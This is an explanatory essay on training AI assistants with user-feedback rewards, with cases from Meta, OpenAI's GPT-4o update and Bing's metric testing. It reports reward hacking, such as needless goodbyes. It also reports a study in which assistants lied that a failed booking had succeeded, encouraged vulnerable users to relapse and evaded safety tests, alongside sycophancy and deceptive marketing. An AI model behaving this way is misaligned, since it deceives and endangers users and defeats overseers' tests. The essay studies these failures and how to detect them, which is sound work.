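Retention is harder to fake than a single reaction. A flattering reply can earn a thumbs-up within seconds, before the user has tried the advice. By the next month, the user may have found out that the recipe failed or that the tax office rejected the form. In the Claude data described earlier, ratings fell when users noticed that something had gone wrong, and retention is measured over a longer period, so users have more time to notice. Returning also takes effort, and people with a good alternative will not keep returning to a service that wastes their time.

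In the experiments at Facebook, YouTube and Bing, judging by long-term use would have led to better decisions. At Facebook and YouTube, better content got less engagement at first but more later. At Bing, a worse ranking immediately raised the number of queries but eventually lowered visits. However, none of these services was a companion that people could become attached to. Chai raised retention for its social chatbots by choosing replies that would keep people talking, so a developer can also increase return visits by making an assistant more engaging.

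Retention also undercounts help that lasts. Suppose one assistant rewrites a user's formulas every week, and another spends an afternoon teaching the user to write them. The first gets 52 visits a year and the second gets one, although many users would say the second served them better. A user who never discovers that an answer was false also has no reason to stay away, so measuring retention over a year instead of a week won't reveal the error.

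## User reactions as a training reward

A developer that trains an assistant on users' reactions needs to know how much of a high score reflects good service. A simple way to think about this is to split the score, which is a proxy, into two parts:

Proxy = value + error

The score reflects both the value, which is how well the reply served the user, and the error, which is everything else that affects the score, such as the user's mood or habit of using exclamation marks.

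Suppose the value and the error are independent and vary equally around zero, and a reply scores 3. Since the two parts behave identically, each contributes half of the score on average, so the reply's expected value is 1.5. If both parts follow a bell curve, the general formula is:

Expected value = score × V / (V + E)

Here V is the variance of the value and E is the variance of the error. If E is three times V, a score of 3 implies an expected value of only 0.75.

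A high score therefore exaggerates how good a reply is, but in this model a higher score still means a better reply on average. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (2022), which studies training that pushes a reward model's score too far, derives the same split and notes that true quality should then rise whenever the score does. In its experiments, quality did not always rise with the score, so random error can't fully explain the problem.

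### When training finds the error

*Embedded Agency* (2019), a paper on the theory of goal-directed systems, describes a worse case, in which strong optimization can reach unusual options where the proxy no longer tracks the goal. This problem may not appear under weaker optimization.

In an invented example, one reply in 1,000 contains a trick, such as extravagant flattery, that raises its error by 12 and lowers its value by 3. Otherwise, value and error follow independent bell curves centered on zero with a standard deviation of 1. A developer generates some replies and keeps the one with the highest score.

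| Replies to choose from | Average score of the chosen reply | Average value of the chosen reply |
|---|---|---|
| 4 | 1.5 | 0.7 |
| 100 | 4.1 | 1.3 |
| 1,000 | 7.6 | −0.9 |

The trick rarely appears among four replies, so choosing the highest-scoring one works well. With 1,000 replies, the trick usually appears, and a reply that uses it nearly always scores highest. The top score keeps rising as replies are added, but the chosen reply is now worse than one picked at random.

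A developer can run into this without comparing 1,000 replies, because training repeats the selection. Suppose each round compares four replies at a time, a reply with the trick always wins, and the model learns to imitate the winners perfectly. The share of replies with the trick then grows from 0.1% to 0.4% after one round, 1.6% after two and 64% after five. Developers usually slow this by penalising the model for drifting far from its original behaviour.

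Goodhart's law is the idea that a measure stops being a good measure once it becomes a target. El-Mhamdi and Hoang (2024), in *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment*, prove that pushing the score too far may merely stop helping or may do harm, depending on how common extreme errors are. Their analysis treats value and error as independent, but flattery is likely to affect both. Majka and El-Mhamdi (2025), in *The Strong, Weak and Benign Goodhart's law*, drop that assumption and give an example in which extreme errors still lead to over-optimization.

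*How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy* (2026) applies similar reasoning to flattery and agreement. It proves that training on human preferences increases sycophancy when sycophantic replies are over-represented among the original model's high-scoring replies. The flattery in the example easily meets this condition.

### Meta's experiment with heart reactions

People who use the Meta AI chatbot can press and hold on a reply to add a heart, which they do for about 0.1% of messages. Han, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning from User Feedback*, describe how Meta trained an assistant to earn more of them:

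1. They chose the signal. Among new users, a heart rate 10 percentage points higher on the first day went with 8% higher odds of still being active in the second week. The figure for thumbs-ups was 5%.
2. They trained a reward model on a million replies to predict whether a reply would get a heart. They included extra examples with hearts, so that these made up 10% of the data. Every reply without a heart counted as a negative example, even if the user never reacts to anything.
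3. They trained three versions of the assistant with rewards for helpfulness (weight 0.7), safety (weight 0.3) and predicted hearts (weight 0, 0.1 or 0.3). The helpfulness and safety rewards came from models trained on expert annotators' judgments.
4. They compared the three versions in an A/B test with at least a million messages from users in each group.

| | Heart weight 0 | Heart weight 0.1 | Heart weight 0.3 |
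|---|---|---|---|
| Change in heart reactions | – | +9.7% | +28% |
| Change in helpfulness score | – | −4% | −16% |
| Replies containing "bye" | 0.72% | 2.0% | 2.8% |

Safety scores also fell, by similar amounts in both versions trained on hearts. Users rarely give a heart to a refusal, so the reward model scored refusals lower even when they were appropriate, and filtering the training data barely helped.

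The gain in hearts is small in absolute terms. Out of a million replies, the original version would get about 1,000 hearts and the version with the highest weight about 1,280. The largest increases came in role-play, relationship support and casual chat.

Training can exploit an error in the reward model. People often gave a heart as they finished a pleasant conversation, so replies containing "bye" were twice as likely as average to get one. The reward model learned this association, and training then made the assistant say goodbye in conversations that weren't over. When one user typed gibberish several times, the assistant said goodbye after every message.

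Han and colleagues report visible reward hacking (exploiting flaws in the reward) only at the highest weight. But the share of replies with "bye" had already nearly tripled at a weight of 0.1, and both versions asked about half as many follow-up questions as the original. Han and colleagues suggest rewarding hearts only when the helpfulness score is also high. In their experiment, each reward had its own set of prompts, so apparently no helpfulness score penalised needless goodbyes on the prompts used for hearts.

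### What the 0.95 correlation validates

Han and colleagues had also tested the reward model on ten versions of the assistant that Meta had not trained directly for hearts. Each version's average score on the same 10,000 prompts correlated at 0.95 with the change in hearts during that version's A/B test. With only ten versions, the true correlation could plausibly be anywhere from about 0.8 to 0.99, which is still high.

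This is good evidence that the reward model predicts hearts, but not that it predicts satisfaction, which the comparison didn't measure. If cheerful versions receive more hearts and the reward model gives cheerful replies higher scores, the correlation will be high whether or not people get correct answers. The reward model was poor at distinguishing factual replies from non-factual ones, and Han and colleagues thought it was probably useful only for improving tone.

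The paper still calls hearts a solid proxy for satisfaction, partly because they are linked to retention. But as with other surrogates, the link may exist because enthusiastic newcomers both give more hearts and come back more often. The A/B test could have helped settle this, but the paper reports only the results for hearts. The reward model correctly predicted that the two trained versions would get more hearts, even though both were less helpful by the annotators' standard.

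### Meta's doubts about user signals

Another Meta team was more cautious. Nie, Guan and colleagues (2026), in *CharacterFlywheel*, describe 15 versions of a model for AI characters that people chat with on Instagram, WhatsApp and Messenger. The team trained models to predict reactions such as a thumbs-up or a reply within ten minutes, but decided that they were unsuitable as direct rewards. It gave four reasons:

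- Users often give no reaction to a clarifying question and a thumbs-up to the final answer, so the predictor favours long answers over useful questions.
- Users often give a thumbs-up at the end of a conversation, where flattery and good wishes are common.
- The ratio of positive to negative reactions differs between uses such as romantic role-play and image generation, so the predictor can score well by recognising the type of conversation.
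- The predictor gives too much weight to how satisfied the user already seemed before the reply.

The team instead relied mainly on trained annotators, who chose the more engaging of two replies. Reward models trained on these choices could also be misleading. The reward model for real users' conversations rated version 12 above the previous version 70.7% of the time, compared with 50–65% for successful versions, while the one for internal testers' conversations did so only 43.7% of the time. In a seven-day A/B test of version 12, engagement among active users fell by 2.9%. The team now treats a win rate above 65% as a warning, although it based that threshold on only a handful of launches.

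Reward models also went out of date quickly. A reward model correctly predicted annotators' choices in live chats collected after its training data only 50–55% of the time, where guessing would give 50%. Training on each new batch raised this to 63–67%. A developer that keeps training against an old reward model may therefore be optimizing for a score that barely reflects the quality of the current model's replies.

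Removing a known bias from the score doesn't always remove the behaviour. The team deleted all emojis before the reward model scored the replies, but the average number per reply still rose from 0.2 to 0.48 over 120 training steps. The model was apparently copying emojis from earlier in the conversations.

### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

OpenAI's GPT-4o was the default model in ChatGPT, which had about 500 million weekly users at the time. The April update combined several changes, including better use of memory, fresher data and a new reward signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. Each change had looked beneficial on its own, but OpenAI believes that together they weakened its primary reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy.

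For example, Meta's helpfulness and safety weights added up to 1, so adding a heart weight of 0.3 reduced their share of the total to 77% without anyone lowering them.

*What OpenAI Did when ChatGPT users lost touch with reality* (Hill and Valentino-DeVries, New York Times, 2025) draws on interviews with more than 40 current and former OpenAI employees. Engineers had made many versions of a ChatGPT update and chose a handful with the best scores on intelligence and safety tests. In A/B tests, users preferred the replies of a version that employees called HH and were more likely to return daily, according to four employees. By then, the rate at which people returned each day or week had become an important measure of success at OpenAI.

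The team responsible for ChatGPT's tone then tried HH and thought it felt off, because it was too eager to keep conversations going and praised users excessively. OpenAI says that it had not specifically asked its testers to look for sycophancy, and that none of its pre-launch tests measured it. Its other tests of behaviour generally looked good. The company chose to rely on the positive numbers rather than the testers' impressions.

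The release began on Thursday, April 24, and finished the next day. Users soon complained that ChatGPT was flattering them absurdly. When one mockingly proposed a "soggy cereal cafe", ChatGPT replied that the idea had potential. Late on Sunday, OpenAI changed ChatGPT's standing instructions, and on Monday it began restoring the previous version, which took about 24 hours.

In its first statement on the episode, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, OpenAI blamed too much focus on short-term feedback and promised to give long-term satisfaction much more weight. But HH had also done better on daily return visits, so a guardrail on them would not have stopped the launch. The A/B test may have been too short for people to tire of the flattery, or flattery may really bring people back. Neither OpenAI nor the Times describes a version with every change except the thumbs reward, so it's unclear how much of the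 problem the reward caused.

The restored version, which employees called GG, was one of "the last couple of" updates that OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, said had been too sycophantic. OpenAI kept GG to avoid losing gains in mathematics, science and coding. If GG was also the baseline in the A/B test, as seems likely, the test compared two sycophantic models and could not show how users would have reacted to one that wasn't.

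OpenAI said afterwards that problems with a model's behaviour could block a launch even when A/B tests looked good, and that it would add tests for sycophancy. It later released GPT-5, which was less validating. In October 2025, Nick Turley, the head of ChatGPT, declared a "Code Orange" and told staff that the safer version wasn't connecting with users. A linked memo set a goal of 5% more daily users by the end of the year. Such a goal gives teams a reason to prefer flattery if it raises daily use, even though the goal doesn't require flattery.

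### Training on simulated users' feedback

Six months before the GPT-4o update, Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024) showed in *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback* that such training could teach an assistant to manipulate and deceive users. They used a language model to play the users, because testing harmful advice on real people would have been unethical. In each round, the assistant talked to the simulated users, and the researchers trained it on the conversations with especially good or bad ratings. The assistant started as Llama-3-8B-Instruct, a small model that Meta had already trained for safety.

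In one setting, the assistant tried to book a ticket with a tool that always failed. Users could not see the failure and tended to give bad ratings if the assistant admitted it. After training, the assistant falsely told users that the booking had succeeded, or discouraged them from travelling. In another setting, users wanted encouragement to do something harmful, such as relapsing into drug use, and the assistant learned to give it.

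Most real users probably wouldn't reward such encouragement, so the researchers repeated the second experiment with only 2% of users rewarding it. The assistant learned to recognise these users from how they described themselves, and it encouraged only them while giving the rest sensible advice. The effect showed little sign of disappearing at even smaller shares. Small shares matter because Sharma and colleagues found signs of severe vulnerability in about one in 300 conversations with Claude, although vulnerable users don't necessarily reward harmful advice.

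Standard tests of sycophancy and toxicity often failed to detect the change, and in the 2% experiment the scores were the same as before training. Adding safety examples, even as 75% of the training data, did little to reduce the harmful behaviour but improved the test scores. Using another model to remove harmful conversations from training stopped the lies about bookings, but the assistant then used subtler ways to steer people away from booking.

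These experiments show what training does when some users reward harmful replies, but they don't measure how many real users reward them. The researchers chose settings where they expected problems and acknowledged that parts of the setup were unrealistic. The conversations had only one or two replies because training on longer ones was too unstable.

*Mitigating Reward Hacking in Preference Reward Models with Evolving Penalties* (2026) trained an assistant on conversations of up to four replies with simulated patients. Scoring longer conversations did not prevent reward hacking, and the assistant used some of the same tricks as in single-reply training, such as asking several questions at once.

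*Safety Training Modulates Harmful Misalignment Under On-Policy RL* (2026) examined which features of a reply raised the reward from users like those in the 2024 study. Hedging and deflection lowered the reward from users who wanted encouragement, and asking questions raised it. On political questions, the reward depended mostly on how well the reply matched the user's beliefs. Whether safety training increases or reduces harmful behaviour "depends on environment design", according to the paper's full title. This is consistent with the mixed results in 2024.

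*LOGIGEN* (2026) compared training an assistant with a predictable simulated user and with a more varied one. The assistant trained with the predictable user earned higher rewards but did worse on real tasks, because it learned to exploit the simulator's habits. *PRISM-X* found that simulated users were more sycophantic than the assistants they talked to, whereas real users were less sycophantic than the assistants. Experiments with simulated users may therefore overstate how readily people reward flattery.

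Better simulators may be useful, though. In *Training User Simulators with Latent Intrinsic Feedback* (2026), a small assistant trained on ratings from a purpose-built simulator met more of users' requirements on a standard benchmark than one trained on a separate AI judge's ratings. A positive reaction can also have unintended side effects. Abdel Sadek, Di Gennaro and Yang (2026) found in *Progressive Misalignment Can Emerge from Benign Recursive Self-Distillation* that repeatedly training a model on its own predictions could erode its safety behaviour, even when a simulated user praised it for refusing harmful requests.

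The problem extends beyond private conversations. El and Zou (2025), in *Moloch's Bargain*, trained models to win over simulated audiences. On social media, a 7.5% increase in engagement came with 188.6% more disinformation. In marketing, a 6.3% increase in sales came with 14.0% more deceptive marketing. The models behaved this way even when instructed to stay truthful.

### How writing answers differs from ranking pages

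Search engines have trained rankings on clicks for years, and clicks contain plenty of error. Three differences make the same approach riskier for assistants.

One difference is that a search engine chooses among pages that other people have written. If no page tells a searcher that their business plan is brilliant, training on clicks won't produce one, but an assistant can write that reply for each user. Website owners do write misleading pages to attract clicks, and the search company can respond by ranking them lower, but with an assistant, the system that earns the reward also writes the text.

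An assistant can also influence the user judgments used as its reward. Someone who opens a disappointing search result can go back and compare it with the others, but someone who asks an assistant whether a contract is safe to sign gets both the verdict and the reasons for believing it from the assistant, and often has nothing else to judge it by. In the booking experiment, the assistant's message was the user's only evidence of whether the booking had worked.

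Williams and colleagues point out that a model usually has no information about the annotator who will judge its reply, so it can exploit only weaknesses that annotators share. But a user's messages may reveal that they are lonely or want approval, and training on that user's ratings can teach the model to respond differently to such people.

The third difference is how finely training adjusts the product. An A/B test like Meta's is used to choose among three versions. To produce each version, Meta ran about 10,000 training steps of 128 examples each and picked the best of four candidate replies for each example, which implies roughly five million scored replies. Training a ranking can involve as many examples, but it can only change the order of existing pages.

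The Bing bug that raised revenue by worsening search results was an accident, and people noticed and fixed it. Training a search engine to increase revenue would have favoured any change that worked this way, including changes too small for anyone to notice. Penalising a model when users reword their questions has the same weakness, since the model can avoid the penalty by making its failures harder to spot.

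### What users notice and annotators miss

The main argument for training on users' reactions is that the alternatives are proxies too. Han and colleagues argue that expert annotators follow guidelines written in advance, while real users have goals and circumstances that the guidelines don't cover. An annotator can check whether a recipe is clear, but can't know that the user has told the assistant they don't own an oven without seeing those conversations. OpenAI's narrower argument for the thumbs reward is that a thumbs-down usually means something went wrong.

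Nie and colleagues found that their characters, in real use, often answered in English when people wrote in Hindi. The reward model trained on annotators' choices also favoured English replies to Hindi messages, so more training against it might have made the problem worse. The team found failures in users' conversations and collected new examples to correct both the characters and the reward model. On a set of difficult cases, the failure rate fell from 75% to 1.5%.

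Don-Yehiya and colleagues found that AI judges often fail to recognise corrections prompted by feedback, especially when a similar model couldn't have fixed the error unaided. A developer that replaced users with AI judges would therefore lose information about the errors its models are least able to detect. The study did not test human annotators, who may miss different corrections.

There is a good case for collecting users' reactions, but a weaker one for using them directly as a reward. Nie and colleagues chose an intermediate option, using predicted thumbs-ups and replies alongside the annotators' reward model to help select training examples. This limits how far training can push the predictions. *Aligning Language Models from User Interactions* (2026) describes another intermediate option, which is to learn from what users write. Its method needs no separate reward model, and follow-up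 messages unrelated to the reply have almost no effect on training.

Developers can also reward later outcomes. *We Need Large Language Models Optimized For Our Well-Being* (2026) proposes measuring regret and progress towards goals instead of what the user endorses at the end of a turn. *Optimizing Sparse Outcomes Through Dense Behavioral Signals via Value-Guided Preference Distillation* (2026) trains on a combination of longer-term behaviours, so that retention never earns a reward on its own, and tracks signs of distress separately. It warns that a company that cared only about engagement could use the same method.

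The GPT-4o update shows that the form of feedback matters. Users' ratings and return visits favoured the new version, while written complaints helped get it withdrawn within days. A thumbs-up rates one reply, and one flattering reply can be pleasant, but the people who complained had noticed that ChatGPT was flattering everyone.

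## Testing a metric before relying on it

A search engine that counts a click as a success only if the user stays on the page for more than 30 seconds will seem to get worse when it adds answers to the results page. *Measuring Metrics* (Dmitriev and Wu, 2016) uses this example to explain why Bing's researchers tested their metrics as well as their search results.

Deng and Shi (2016) noted in *Data-Driven Metric Development for Online Controlled Experiments* that little had been published on using data to develop metrics. Like Budylin and colleagues, they emphasised sensitivity (whether the metric moves when quality changes) and directionality (whether it moves the right way). To measure either, a team needs cases in which it already knows whether quality rose or fell.

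### Past experiments as a test set

A team can test a new metric on old A/B tests by calculating it from their logs, without waiting for new experiments. Large companies have plenty of these tests. *Top Challenges from the first Practical Online Controlled Experiments Summit* (Gupta, Kohavi and colleagues, 2019) reports that 13 organisations had together tested more than 100,000 changes in a year.

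Bing kept a random sample of recent experiments and a hand-picked set in which each experiment was labelled positive if the change was good for users and negative if it was bad. To label them, a panel of analysts reviewed each experiment with its owner, using user studies, user feedback and any other evidence they had. They deliberately included experiments in which the current metrics had failed. The researchers could not label all launched changes as good, because some launches had no effect on users and some experiments only served to study behaviour. They also avoided relying on existing metrics alone, since a new metric would then have scored well for repeating the old ones' mistakes.

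Dmitriev and Wu then scored each metric in two ways:

Sensitivity = experiments in which the metric changed significantly / all experiments

Label agreement = experiments in which it changed significantly in the right direction / all experiments

For each metric, the "right" direction was whichever one matched more of the labels. When a change led people to click on more ads or enter more queries, whether per user or per session, it had usually made Bing worse for them. The bug that raised both queries and revenue was therefore an extreme case of a common pattern.

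Sessions per user, the metric central to Bing's criterion, had the lowest label agreement of the common metrics tested. The main reason was that it rarely moved, which in this formula counts against a metric as much as moving the wrong way. Bing looked for a more sensitive substitute. Dmitriev reports in *A/B Testing at Scale* that the share of successful sessions predicted changes in sessions per user.

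The test set also showed which details of a metric mattered. Bing had measured users' effort by the time to their first click. Switching to the time to the first click of at least 30 seconds almost doubled sensitivity and tripled label agreement. But changing the 30-second threshold to 15 or 60 seconds made little difference across more than 100 experiments. A fixed threshold judges individual clicks badly, but in an A/B test many of its mistakes occur about equally often in both groups and cancel out.

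The labels, though careful, are still opinions, and a hand-picked set may not resemble the changes a company usually tests. Dmitriev and Wu therefore encouraged analysts to repeat their checks on the random sample. Because that sample had no labels, analysts could use it to confirm that a metric was sensitive, but not that it moved in the right direction.

### Why a large test can still miss an effect

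Teams often judge sensitivity by calculating how many users a test needs. Microsoft's *Beyond Power Analysis* explains why this is not enough, using a split that comes from Deng and Shi:

P(detecting an effect) = P(the change affects the metric) × P(a significant result, if it does)

The usual calculation covers only the second term. Microsoft Teams, for example, used time spent in its app as a main metric. In a one-week test with all users, the metric could detect a change of 0.3%, which seemed good enough. But when the team applied it to past tests with known effects, it failed to detect nearly all of them. The team replaced it with a version that limited extreme values and took the logarithm of the rest.

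If a metric rarely responds to changes, a large share of its significant results will also be false alarms. Suppose 10% of changes affect a metric and a test detects 80% of those effects. The metric then moves for a real reason in 8% of tests. Another 4.5% of tests show a significant result by chance (5% of the remaining 90%). More than a third of the significant results (4.5 out of 12.5) are therefore false.

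In a small test, an effect may reach significance only if chance exaggerates it. *Power Analysis is Essential* (Kohavi, Linowski and colleagues, 2025) re-examined a published claim that rounding the corners of buttons raised clicks by 55%. Much larger tests suggested little or no effect. An experiment like the original would be a poor choice for a test set because its label might be wrong.

### Deliberately worsened versions

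A team can be more confident in labeling a change as harmful if it designed the change to do harm. Microsoft's *STEDII Properties of a Good Metric* suggests checking especially important metrics with A/B tests whose outcome is certain. Bing's test of an older ranking and Airbnb's test with a random listing at the top both worked this way. A team can also vary the amount of damage to find the smallest loss of quality its metric detects.

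The opposite check is an A/A test, in which both groups get the same service. A metric should then show a significant difference only about 5% of the time. If it does so more often, something is wrong with the data or the calculation.

Deliberately making results worse to test a metric gives some users worse service, so the test should be small and short. The test also covers only the kinds of damage the team thought of. A metric that detects a random result at the top may still miss a well-written page with outdated medical advice.

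### Guardrails and holdout groups

Even a good main metric misses some kinds of harm, and guardrail metrics are meant to catch them. Kohavi (2013), in *Large Scale Experimentation at Bing*, describes a test that added extra links to ads. The main goal was to raise revenue without harming user engagement metrics. Revenue rose, but those metrics got worse, probably because the ads took up more space. After the team showed fewer ads per query, the feature no longer harmed the engagement metrics and still earned tens of millions of dollars more a year.

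Microsoft recommends metrics such as sessions per user as guardrails because they are hard to improve but fall easily. It looks doubtful that they fall easily for search, since people used Bing almost as often when its results were deliberately made worse. A guardrail has to be sensitive enough to detect the harm it is meant to prevent.

*A Dirty Dozen* (Dmitriev, Gupta and colleagues, 2017) describes a test on Microsoft's MSN website that found a 0.5% rise in page views per user, which was not statistically significant. The margin of error was about five percentage points either way, so the test could not rule out a substantial loss. It is safer to decide beforehand how large a loss is acceptable, and to launch a change only if the test rules out a larger one.

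Guardrails apply to one test at a time. To measure the combined effect of many launches, a company can use a holdout group, which keeps an older version for months while everyone else gets the changes. Suppose ten launches each appeared to raise successful searches by 0.3%, or about 3% in total. If the other users end up only 1% ahead of the holdout group, the tests together overstated the benefit. Chance may have exaggerated some effects, or several changes may have helped with the same searches.

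Bing kept 10% of eligible users out of its experiments in a global holdout group, which it changed once a year. During a long comparison, people delete the cookies that identify them or switch devices, which can move them between groups. Dmitriev also warns that those who remain until the end differ from the average user. A holdout group misses real improvements, too.

### When a correct number misleads

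Dmitriev and colleagues list 12 ways teams at Microsoft misread A/B test results. In many of them, the tested change did move the metric, but the usual interpretation of that movement was wrong.

In one test, Microsoft replaced the Outlook.com button on MSN's home page with one that opened the desktop mail app. Clicks on the mail button rose by 28%, and clicks on the button next to it rose by 27%, but measures of satisfaction and retention did not change significantly. The extra clicks on the mail button also fell rapidly from day to day. According to Microsoft, people expected the old page, clicked again when the app opened, and perhaps tried the neighbouring button to see whether it worked. The company stopped the test early.

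In the other example, MSN moved a group of links from near the bottom of its home page to a higher position, and the share of views that led to a click fell by 40%. This looked like a failure, but clicks on the links had risen by 74%. The number of times people saw them had risen by 200%, so the rate fell only because views grew faster than clicks:

1.74 / 3.00 = 0.58

This rough calculation gives a fall of 42%, close to the reported 40%, which was an average over individual users. Clicks on the page as a whole were flat and revenue rose, so Microsoft judged the result good. That judgment depends on revenue, and it doesn't show that readers found better articles.

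### A procedure for an assistant's reward signal

A developer can apply similar checks to a reward signal before using it in training:

1. Build pairs of replies to the same message in which one reply is known to be better. Include flattering but wrong answers.
2. Check whether the signal gives the better reply the higher score, and report the results separately for each kind of pair.
3. Compare the scores of ordinary replies with delayed outcomes, such as whether code ran or advice held up.
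4. Train the model, then repeat the first three steps with replies from the new version.

To build the pairs, a developer can start with a correct reply and add an error, or choose problems whose answers a program can check. Otherwise, experts have to decide which reply is better, and they should do so without seeing the signal's scores. The developer also has to keep the pairs out of the reward model's training data.

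The table shows ten invented pairs. The signal is a reward model that predicts thumbs-ups on a scale from 0 to 1.

| Better reply | Worse reply | Score of better reply | Score of worse reply | Correct order? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Code that passes its tests | Code that crashes | 0.82 | 0.41 | Yes |
| Recipe with the oven temperature | Same recipe without it | 0.74 | 0.58 | Yes |
| Answer to the question | Answer to a different question | 0.79 | 0.22 | Yes |
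| Summary with the main finding | Summary without it | 0.68 | 0.55 | Yes |
| Reply in the user's language | Same reply in another language | 0.77 | 0.30 | Yes |
| Instructions in the right order | Same instructions in the wrong order | 0.71 | 0.49 | Yes |
| Correct train time | Needless refusal | 0.80 | 0.15 | Yes |
| Correct sum with the working | Sum with an obvious slip | 0.73 | 0.60 | Yes |
| Warning that a business plan loses money on each sale | Praise for the plan and its founder | 0.46 | 0.88 | No |
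| Correction of a mistake in the user's proof | Praise for an "elegant" proof | 0.52 | 0.81 | No |

The signal gets all eight ordinary pairs right and both flattering pairs wrong. Its overall score of 8 out of 10 might look good enough to train on, but it mostly reflects the mix of pairs. With 98 ordinary pairs and two flattering ones, the same signal would get 98% right and be just as dangerous, because training would still reward flattery.

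Two flattering pairs can raise a suspicion about a signal but can't confirm it, because random guessing would get both wrong a quarter of the time. Measuring a true accuracy of 80% on flattering pairs to within about five percentage points would take roughly 250 pairs.

The developer also has to decide how much wrong answers matter. Dmitriev and Wu tried a more general formula for label agreement:

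Label agreement = (w₁ × right − w₂ × wrong) / all

The weights w₁ and w₂ add up to 1. Bing mostly set w₂ to 0, which ignores wrong movements, because these usually had known causes and the analyst could spot them from other metrics. During training, no analyst reviews each score, so it makes sense to penalise wrong answers.

Suppose a second signal gets seven of the ten pairs right and ties on the other three, including both flattering ones. The first signal scores higher with Bing's usual weights (0.8 to 0.7), but the second scores higher with equal weights (0.35 to 0.30). The second signal is safer for training because it doesn't push the model towards flattery.

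These checks test the reward model, which can score stored replies without involving users. To find out how people would rate the flattering answers, a developer has to show them wrong answers. The developer could do this with volunteers and harmless mistakes, and correct the mistakes afterwards, but not with advice about medicine or debt.

### Comparing scores with later outcomes

A developer can use pairs to check whether the signal detects known differences, and delayed outcomes to check whether it is informative about ordinary use. For code, the developer can run each program and compare the results with the scores. Suppose 85% of programs in the highest-scoring fifth of replies run correctly before training, compared with 50% in the lowest-scoring fifth. If the figures after training are 62% and 60%, the score has almost stopped distinguishing programs that work from programs that don't.

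Advice takes longer to check. The developer could ask a random sample of users a month later whether the tax office accepted the form or the repair lasted.

Outcomes are imperfect proxies too. For example, the faulty database command described earlier would run without an error message. Good advice can turn out badly by chance, so only averages over many users are informative. If the developer also uses an outcome as a reward, that outcome stops being an independent check.

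### Repeating the check after training

The developer needs to test the reward model on new pairs made from the trained model's replies, because the original ten pairs would get the same scores as before. Suppose the reward model is always wrong in comparisons where flattery matters and always right in the rest. If flattery matters in 2% of comparisons before training and 40% afterwards, its accuracy on the model's replies falls from 98% to 60%, even though the reward model has not changed.

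A developer can keep a small random holdout group of users on a model trained without the new signal and compare their outcomes with other users' over several months. The two models should otherwise be the same, so that the signal's effect isn't mixed with the effects of other changes. The GPT-4o update had this problem because it introduced several changes together.

Several of the 2025 and 2026 studies described earlier followed parts of this procedure. Don-Yehiya and colleagues tested an AI judge on replies with known errors. Han and colleagues compared Meta's heart predictor with A/B tests, but only checked how well it predicted hearts.

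Nie and colleagues came closer to the last step by remeasuring their reward models as their characters changed, though they judged each launch by engagement. Kongsilp made the most important comparison, between what a reader concluded from customers' messages and the true results of their requests, but the customers were simulated.

### Costs and blind spots

Labelling takes the most work. With 250 pairs for each of four kinds of error, two experts who each spend 15 minutes on every pair need 500 hours. Much of this work has to be repeated after training, because the new model writes new replies. Dmitriev and Wu call their own labelling slow and expensive, even though Bing could reuse its labels for every new metric. Waiting for delayed outcomes adds weeks or months, and a competitor may launch first.

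The procedure can detect only the problems that someone includes in the pairs or measures as an outcome. OpenAI's tests before the GPT-4o update did not measure sycophancy, and a few hundred flattering pairs might have filled that gap. But probably no one at Meta would have thought to write pairs that test for needless goodbyes before the assistant started saying them. A developer who reads a random sample of the trained model's conversations has some chance of noticing problems that no one anticipated.

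If the experts who label the pairs share a mistaken belief, the signal will appear most accurate when it repeats their mistake. Comparing single replies also cannot reveal harm that builds up over many conversations, such as dependence on the assistant.
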